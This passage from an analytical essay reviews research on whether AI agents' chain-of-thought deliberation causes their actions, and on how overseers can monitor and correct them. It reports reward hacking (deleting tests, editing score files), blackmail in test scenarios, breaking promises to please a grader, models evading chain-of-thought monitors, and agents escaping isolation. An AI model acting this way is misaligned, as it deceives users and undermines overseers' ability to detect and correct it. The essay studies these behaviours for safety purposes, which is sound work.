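The goal raises the rate of deletion from 10% to 70%, a total effect of 60 percentage points. When the agent has the goal but deliberates as it would without it, the rate is 50%, so 40 points are a direct effect. The other 20 points come from the goal's effect on deliberation.

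The split can depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose an agent without the goal deletes the test 15% of the time when it goes through the deliberation of an agent that has the goal. Deliberation then contributes only 5 percentage points (15 − 10). This makes sense because the thought that deletion will raise the score mostly influences agents that care about the score.

Deliberation could also affect what an agent does without mediating the goal's effect. If thinking about the user's needs prevented the agent from deleting tests in one run out of five, whether or not the agent had the scoring goal, that thinking would save many tests, but none of the goal's effect would pass through it.

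With a language model, researchers could try to measure the 50% rate by copying the chain of thought from a run without the goal into a run with it. But this would hold only the text fixed. Any deliberation in the activations could still change with the goal, and researchers would wrongly count its effect as a direct effect of the goal.

### Choices that a probe can read before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether reasoning models decide before or after they think. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, which agents make constantly. Their main experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of test questions. The first, When2Call, includes cases where the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't help. The second, from the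 BFCL benchmark, combines simple requests that a tool can meet with requests that don't match the available tools.

The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether it would call a tool. Just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.9 in the other. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case in which the model goes on to call a tool above a random case in which it doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then became almost perfect by the end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time.

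Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether this early state influences the choice. They took the average difference between activations that preceded tool calls and activations that preceded other responses, then steered the models by adding or subtracting it. They used 100 new cases for each direction, model and question set. The table shows the share of choices that changed under the strongest steering when the models reasoned before choosing.

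| Model and questions | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of choices changed as 7% to 79%. The upper figure matches these results, but the lowest rate was 11% under the strongest steering and 3% under the weakest. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false decision changed no choices, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the network.

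The models often justified the new choice. Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the ordinary reasoning. When steering made Qwen3-4B start calling tools on When2Call, these judges agreed on 58 of the changed choices. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally says that it can't play the song. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song played, and set the volume to 100. When steered away from tools, the models invented much less and more often hedged or wavered.

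### Why an early choice does not make later reasoning idle

These results show that a state present before the reasoning predicts the choice, and that steering along the same direction can change the choice. But Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models during the reasoning, so the steering may have changed the choice by changing the reasoning. There is some evidence for this in Qwen3-4B's results on When2Call, where the strongest steering towards tools changed 62% of choices when the model reasoned first and 29% with reasoning turned off. If the reasoning had no effect, we would expect similar rates. However, steering acts for longer on a model that writes more, so the difference may not be due to the reasoning alone.

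The invented justifications may also affect what the model does. In the "Baby Shark" case, the model may have made up an argument for a choice it had already made, or the steering may have produced the bad argument, which then led to the choice. To find out, someone would have to copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered model and see whether that model makes the same choice about the volume.

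Predicting a choice also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is unnecessary. The figures in a bookkeeper's column fix the total before she starts to add, so anyone with a calculator could predict what she will write, but she still has to add them to get the total. If no tool can meet a request, a competent model will usually work this out and decline. A probe that detects the mismatch as the model reads the request can predict this choice, even if the model declines only because of its reasoning. Timing alone can't settle whether the reasoning was needed, just as it can't when brain activity precedes the pressing of a button. In fewer than a fifth of cases, the probe's early result also differed from its result at the end.

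### Cutting the reasoning short

A more direct test of the written chain of thought is to change it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) collected chains from three models working on maths, logic and science problems. They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately.

In most chains, the model's confidence rose abruptly at a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the *commitment boundary*. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Its boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the chain, depending on the problems, while the boundary for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it often came only 13% to 23% of the way through. The models often went on to question and recheck the answer, but this later reasoning, which Scalena and colleagues call epiphenomenal, had little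 effect on it.

Their method can't measure how often a whole chain is idle, because they kept only chains that had helped. They dropped a chain if the model could answer correctly without it, or if the chain raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the remaining chains, the reasoning before the boundary clearly mattered. In many of gpt-oss-20b's chains, the model was confident in a different answer before it switched.

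The reasoning after the boundary adds little when it is sound, but errors in it can still change the model's answer. Scalena and colleagues randomly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about difficult competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers up to the boundary. When they altered half the numbers, the rates fell to 72% and 27%.

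Checks after the boundary look useless partly because most of them found nothing wrong. If a check had found a mistake, the model would have changed its answer, and the boundary would probably have come later. So we can't conclude that these checks are useless just because they didn't change the answer.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated from a model's activations how strongly it already favoured the correct answer at each reasoning step, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the estimate and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches detected, the estimate had largely stopped changing but the text still looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning off at one of them gave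 accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

This is good evidence that many individual steps are idle, but a mismatch in timing doesn't prove it. A person writing a proof may know how it will end several lines early *because of* the lines she has already written. Li and colleagues also found that written reasoning tended to help most on the problems where the timing matched least. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one set of planning problems, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if poor timing meant the whole chain was useless.

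### Planting errors and swapping steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its chain of reasoning, removed everything after that step, and had the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths (where the model's ordinary accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions (74.8%) and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks (57.9%). Its written reasoning therefore seemed to have more influence where its ordinary accuracy was lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. A third model, which had learned from a system trained specially to reason, followed the planted errors less often.

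One problem with this comparison is that the errors differed between tasks. In the school maths, Jia and Mu altered a number or an operation, while in the other tasks they inserted false statements, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. They therefore also tried each kind of error on the tasks where they hadn't used it.

| Planted error | Wrong answers on school maths | Wrong answers on harder tasks |
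|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% (multistep arithmetic only) |
| False statement | 6.5% | 40.9% (all the tasks) |

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the kind of error. I think this understates the importance of the kind of error. Difficulty may explain most of the difference between tasks, but the kind of error evidently matters a great deal within multistep arithmetic, where false statements led to a wrong answer in at most 24.2% of cases, compared with 64.5% for altered numbers.

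On easy questions, the model usually continued as if the planted error were not there. Jia and Mu conclude that it ignores its own reasoning on such questions. But its resistance to the error shows only that one false sentence doesn't determine its answer. If it writes a correct step after the false one, it may still need that step to reach the answer.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared editing a model's written reasoning with changing the activations behind it. The researchers gave two Qwen3 models made-up facts connecting nonsense words, and questions that required following two to six of these connections. The models had to write down the word they reached at each step. When the researchers replaced one of these words and let Qwen3-4B continue, it gave the answer that followed from the new word in 88.2% of cases.

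They then left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations at that word, in one layer of the network, with activations from a run in which the model had written the other word. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers put the same activations somewhere unrelated. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the stated steps contribute. Replacing the activations may also understate it, because the original word is still in the text and the model can draw on it in other layers. On either measure, Qwen3-4B used most of the steps it wrote.

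Difficulty had a different effect in this experiment. The rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of how many steps a question needed. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step questions.

### Why these experiments give different results

The experiments change different things, so they answer different questions about the text.

| Study | Main change to the reasoning | What it tests |
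|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Remove the end of the chain | Whether the model still needs the rest |
| Li and colleagues | Replace or cut at steps where the answer already seems settled | Whether those steps add anything |
| Jia and Mu | Plant an error and remove what follows | Whether the model follows its text when the text is wrong |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | Swap one step for another that leads to a different answer | Whether the model uses what the step states |

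A chain of reasoning can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model's answer may depend on the first half of its reasoning but not the second, even though the model corrects an obvious mistake in either half.

The tasks also differ in how easily the model can do without the text. In school maths, it can often work out a step again from the question. With nonsense words, it can't rely on what it remembers from training, and it may be unable to follow several connections without writing down its progress. This would explain why the text matters so much for Qwen3-4B even on the shortest questions, but not why the smaller model used its steps less as the questions got longer. That second result is less certain, since Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could use only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs.

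The written chain of thought can therefore affect what a model does, although many of its sentences have no effect, perhaps including the statements about survival that Macar and colleagues removed from blackmail runs. Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, where the model needs intermediate results to find the answer. An agent deciding whether to delete a test may have nothing comparable to calculate, so its chain of thought could have less effect on its decision.

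### Planning without text

Even if the text an agent writes doesn't affect what it does, the agent may deliberate in its activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. The network writes no text, and its designers gave it no separate world model or planning procedure. It learned to play by reinforcement learning, and it updates its internal state three times before each move.

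Bush and colleagues used probes to read from the network, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these readings formed routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

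To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. When they tried to redirect a box instead of the player, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

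This is strong evidence that at least some deliberation changes what an AI agent does, provided we count what the network does as deliberation. The network forms routes, appears to compare them, and acts on the result. The comparison is the least well-supported step, because the evidence that the network evaluates its routes comes mostly from examples.

### Unwritten reasoning in language models

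In July 2026, Anthropic published similar evidence about language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activations for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to say the word now or later. Comparing the model's current activations with these directions gives a list of words the model is disposed to use, even if it never writes them.

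For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to state the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered "8" without mentioning a spider, but "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Similar swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 questions.

The model read that it had previously chosen A and that the outcome had made it either happy or sad, then had to choose A or B. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens before it answered, and swapping them could also reverse its choice.

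The researchers also removed the ten most active of these directions at each point in the text. The most extensive version of this removal brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected simpler tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces the model's need to keep them in its activations.

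If so, experiments that change only the text may underestimate how much it contributes to the answer. A model might normally use the text but reach the same answer from its activations when the chain is cut. The text would then be a cause with a backup, like the discount on avocados in Capraru's example.

One of the researchers' examples resembles the deleted test. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. But the researchers report only lens readings for this case, so we don't know whether that representation affected what the model did.

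In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the model's directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, it wrote that it was in a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Representing the scenario as artificial was therefore one of the things that kept the model from blackmail, though it still did not attempt it in most runs. The model's written reasoning also changed, so we can't tell from this result how much of the effect passed through the text.

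### Whether deliberation can change goals

Deliberation clearly gives AI agents new intermediate goals. For example, an agent that works out that it needs a password may start to look for one. It is disputed whether deliberation can also change what an agent wants for its own sake. Humeans such as Sinhababu deny that it can, unless the reasoning starts from another desire. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in AI agents.

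The experiments so far fit the Humean view, but they could hardly have contradicted it, because the researchers changed only how each system carried out its task. The Sokoban network took a longer route but still put the boxes on their targets. When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude gave a different answer but was still trying to answer the question.

The closest evidence on the other side comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens in those situations, and removing the corresponding directions largely undid the improvement.

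This suggests that what a model would say on reflection is connected to what it does when nobody asks it to reflect. But the change came from developers adjusting the weights, so the model did not reason its way to new goals. Its goals may not have changed. The training could have made it more likely to notice that honesty was at stake, and its existing aversion to dishonesty could then have changed its behavior.

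An agent's goals might change during a run even though its weights stay fixed. After a long chain of thought, it might pursue something it would not have pursued at the start.

An experiment would have to distinguish a new goal from a new belief. Suppose the coding agent thinks about the user's needs and then decides not to delete the failing test. It may have come to care about her needs, or it may have realised that she would notice the deletion and lower its score. Researchers could copy its reasoning into other tasks where deleting a test is certain to raise the score and the user will never find out. For comparison, they could give the agent the same facts without the argument about her needs. If the agent left the tests alone only when it was given the argument, a change of goal would plausibly explain this. A Humean could still reply that the argument had drawn the agent's attention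 to a desire it had all along.

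## What oversight could act on: goals, beliefs or deliberation

An overseer who finds that a coding agent has deleted a useful test will want to stop it from doing so again. She could retrain the agent so that it no longer pursues a passing score against the user's interests. She could correct its belief that it is allowed to delete tests. Or she could work on its deliberation, either reading its reasoning and stepping in when it starts to favor deleting a test, or teaching it to reason differently. Which remedy works depends on what caused the deletion.

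### What each remedy would have to change

The invented numbers for Sinhababu's formula show how retraining differs from correcting a belief. Before the agent thought about misleading the user, it had a net motivation of 7.2 to delete the test and 5 to fix the program. Suppose it also has an aversion of strength 6 to doing what its user forbids, but doesn't realise that she forbids deleting tests. Once she tells it, its motivation to delete the test falls to 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, which is less than 5, so it fixes the program.

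If the aversion had a strength of only 2, the motivation to delete would fall to 5.2, and the agent would delete the test knowing that the overseer had forbidden it. She would then have to change what the agent wants, either by strengthening its aversion to breaking rules or by reducing its desire for a passing run from 10 to below about 2.7, at which point it would prefer to fix the program even if it thought it could delete the test. Correcting a belief takes little effort, but it works only if the agent already has a desire that the new belief makes relevant. Retraining doesn't have this limitation, but developers can change a desire only indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour and seeing what the agent learns from it.

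What the overseer could achieve by working on deliberation depends on which view of deliberation is right.

| If deliberation... | Reading it | Changing it |
|---|---|---|
| has no effect on the act | can at most give evidence of what the agent will do | leaves the act as it was |
| carries part of a goal's effect | also shows part of what causes the act | prevents some deletions, but the goal can still lead to others |
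| can revise goals | also shows the agent's goals changing | can alter what the agent pursues in later tasks |

In the invented mediation example, changing the deliberation of an agent that has the scoring goal would prevent 20 deletions in every 100 runs, and removing the goal would prevent 60.

If deliberation can revise an agent's goals, an overseer has a reason to argue with the agent, as she might with a colleague. Deliberation is then also a risk, because an agent that passed every check after training could reason its way to a worse goal during a long task. Nobody appears to have tested for this directly, so the practical dispute is mostly about how much of an agent's behavior depends on its deliberation.

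### Changing what an agent believes about its scorer

GPT-5 cheated much less when instructed to report flawed tests, but the instructions could have changed its beliefs about the user's wishes or about the scorer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these two possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through its reinforcement learning, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

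They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents implying that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

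| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that wanted to do what the leadership preferred would have broken its promise more often under the conditions in the right-hand column. The late version broke it less often, so it evidently cared more about what the grader would reward. The experiment doesn't show whether it wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

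Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test. Some models did recognise the simpler version as a test, and one wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. But training on documents adjusts the weights, so it may change more than one belief. The early version of o3 broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. Comparing matched copies removes much of this problem. The rates still don't describe the released o3, which also had safety training.

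A different belief about the grader reduced promise-breaking from 87% to 9%, which is encouraging for an overseer who wants to correct beliefs. But the model's goal stayed the same, so it would presumably start breaking promises again if it later believed that the grader rewarded completion.

Retraining can have the same problem. Suppose developers penalise the coding agent whenever it deletes a useful test. It may come to care about the user's tests, or it may only learn that this scorer penalises deletion. Højmark and colleagues warn that training that only updates a model's beliefs about rewards in particular settings will not generalise as far as training that changes its preferences. Developers could therefore think they had changed the agent's objective when they had only changed its beliefs about what is rewarded.

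Rewarding the deletion would be worse than teaching the agent one bad habit. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

### Evidence without control

A chain of thought could predict an agent's action without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Suppose the scoring goal leads the agent to write "deleting this test will raise my score" and separately leads it to delete the test. An overseer who reads the sentence in time can block the deletion, but removing the sentence would not change whether the agent deletes the test.

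OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Meeting this definition requires only evidence about that behaviour. The paper also reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that asking them follow-up questions helps further. Both findings could be true even if the chain of thought had no effect on what the model did.

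Deliberation can also cause an action without being readable. The network that played Sokoban wrote no text, so researchers had to use probes to find the plans that guided its moves.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why the text might be good evidence. First, models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers from earlier to later. Only text that the model has written can carry a result from a later layer back to an earlier one, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

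The difference matters because a model that needs the text can't do the task without it. The text is then a cause of what the model does, which makes it more reliable evidence. A tendency to think out loud could disappear without affecting what the model can do. Even when the text is necessary, it may be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues point out that the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

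An agent can delete a test with very little reasoning, so an overseer reading its chain of thought would be relying on its tendency to think out loud. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, probably do need difficult reasoning. They treat this as an open question, which matters more as people trust agents with dangerous but simple actions. The o3 versions also don't always think out loud. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, they took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but wrote about graders in only 30–32%, so at least 7% of transcripts must have contained such an action with no written reasoning about graders.

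Several ordinary development choices could weaken the evidence further. More reinforcement learning on results alone might lead models away from readable language. Training a model to give answers that look good can also affect its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can hide an aim without removing it.

Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training the reasoning directly. They say that doing so could make models reason more safely, and that a large improvement in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability. How good this trade-off is depends on whether the reasoning affects the agent's choices. If it does, developers may get better choices in return for the evidence they give up. If it doesn't, they give up that evidence and the new reasoning doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

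### Where monitoring stands

Earlier evidence had reassured OpenAI, as the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* indicates. A model that can't control what it writes to itself is less able to keep an aim out of the text. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

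These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade its monitors, so they measure Astra's ability to do so rather than its tendency to. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. If the flags depended partly on what the agents wrote, rather than only on what they did, some of this drop could come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour.

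OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. It also wants ways of auditing models that don't rely on the chain of thought. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says the balance between alignment and monitoring depends on the stage of development. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on isolating the model from other systems. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access. This order seems sensible because monitoring is most useful when nobody yet knows what the agent has learned to pursue.

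Monitoring can now cover a model's activations as well as its text. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes check activations for warning signs, other models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can review a whole run before deciding whether to call in a person. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had developed these safeguards with that attack in mind, so the replay is a weak test of how they would handle something new. An incident in September provides better evidence, because the system flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person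 began to review the alert three minutes later.

In both cases, an alarm could help people stop the agents whether or not the agents' written reasoning helped cause their actions. But stopping an agent doesn't change what it will try next time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after it took unwanted actions during long tasks. In addition to adding monitoring, OpenAI worked on the model's alignment before restoring limited access.

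Two other developments make the future of this evidence uncertain. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, less by Astra than because other companies might take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Separately, OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. The company presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

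In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi describes a four-month outside assessment, now under way, in which six people from Apollo Research work within OpenAI. One claim they will examine is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight would be detectable.

### Teaching an agent to reason from principles

Developers can try to improve an agent's deliberation as well as read it. In *deliberative alignment*, they train a model to reason about written principles before it acts. OpenAI says its models can use this method to consider the company's safety policies when they respond to a potentially unsafe request. A coding agent trained this way might recall that it should not remove checks its user relies on, notice that the failing test is one of them, and leave it alone. On the desire-belief account, the principle gives the agent a belief about what it may do,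 but the agent still needs a desire to comply.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this kind of training makes models less likely to scheme. Højmark and colleagues report that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. One explanation is that such a model learned what earns reward in the training scenarios without coming to care about the principles.

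The same awareness makes safety tests hard to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done this, because it attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed its representations of the scenario as fake, and then only in some runs.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked whether teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour helps. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then tested it in other scenarios, measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

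| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples in which the AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Examples in which it also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of such examples | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed good behaviour in scenarios much like those in the test, yet the training had little effect. Examples with better explanations had a much larger effect. The researchers then matched the best result with far less text, using conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In the last step of producing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered as well as the subject of the conversations.

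This is the best evidence so far that teaching reasons generalises better than teaching behaviour, since the advice conversations were so unlike the situations in the test. It is weaker evidence about whether teaching reasons works better than teaching rules, because Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without good explanations, and the better examples may have differed in other ways. To compare the two directly, researchers could teach one coding agent that it must never delete a test, and teach another that tests matter because they let the user check whether the program works. Both agents should keep a useful test. But if they could disable the test without deleting it, only the agent that had learned the reason would be likely to see that this was just as bad. That agent might also be willing to remove an obsolete test.

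The experiment also doesn't show that the model behaves better *because* it deliberates. The explanations were part of what the model wrote to users, and the researchers had switched off its private reasoning in the training examples. Learning to give good explanations may have changed the model's goals, so that it now avoids blackmail without deliberating. The overseer would welcome this, but in that case she would have used reasons in training to change the model's goals, not the deliberation that precedes each act.

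### Giving the same behaviour a different rationale

Another training method supports the idea that a rationale can affect what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour with an added instruction that asked for it, then tested the models without the instruction. In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. A model that had seen "You always speak in Spanish" with each example later answered in English, though often still in capitals.

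Models that learn to write insecure code often start to behave badly in other ways, such as expressing hostility to people. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, it misbehaved in these other ways much less than a model trained on the same code alone. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also reduced this misbehaviour. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. Earlier researchers had found that insecure code did less damage when the training examples presented it as educational, and Tan and colleagues think this works in the same way.

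Some researchers suggest that instructing a model to do something during training makes the behaviour less surprising, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. A model that learns to delete tests without being told to may become the kind of agent that cheats, whereas a model whose instructions ask for the deletion is just following them. The two would behave identically in training but differently elsewhere.

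Tan and colleagues' explanation requires only that the instruction make the training examples easier to predict, not that the model consider it as a reason. Their results therefore need not show that agents act on the reasons they learn. They support a way of influencing the learned objective, but provide little evidence about whether deliberation later changes what the agent does.

Inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was gone, so a coding agent might go on deleting tests even if it did not become hostile or deceptive in general. Telling the models at test time that they write insecure code could bring back the wider misbehaviour, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties for detected cheating, using a small model that can overwrite the tests scoring its code. The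 best of these interventions matched the performance of models trained where such cheating was impossible.

### Whether a bad objective will take over the deliberation

A general objection to working on deliberation is that an agent with a bad objective will use whatever reasoning ability it has to pursue that objective. An agent taught to consider the user's needs may conclude that she needs a clean test run, and one given a principle against deleting useful tests will conclude that the test it is about to delete is not useful.

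Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, observed something like this. They rewarded a small model for favouring one kind of answer, such as recommending a larger payoff later over a smaller one now. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what it had learned to do. The same happened when they trained it to prefer safe options and gave it principles in favour of risk, so the effect was not limited to harmful requests. A small model checking the answers was sometimes less accurate when it could read these justifications, but a more capable one was rarely misled.

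The set-up may have exaggerated the effect. In the main experiment, the model had to say which answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which encourages it to defend a choice it has already made. When Howe and Carroll simply told it to follow the principles, twisted reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. They also trained the model repeatedly towards a single preference until it earned close to the maximum reward. A principle might have more chance to affect the outcome in a model with several competing desires.

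The reply to the objection is that many failures come from mistaken beliefs about what is permissible, not from a bad objective. For example, clear instructions were enough to make Gemini 2.5 Pro comply with shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues similarly trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so Claude had not learned how to behave when it could act by itself, and it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. An agent with such a gap may need to work out what its principles require in a new kind of situation, and reasoning could help it do so.

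This reply is incomplete, as the late version of o3 shows. Its behaviour also changed greatly with its beliefs, but the beliefs that mattered were about the grader. A good response to clearer instructions therefore fits either explanation. To distinguish them, the overseer would have to convince the coding agent that its user forbids deleting the test but the grader will reward it for deleting it. If the agent keeps the test, it had probably misjudged what the user allows. If it deletes the test, clearer instructions will help only as long as it expects the grader to enforce them.
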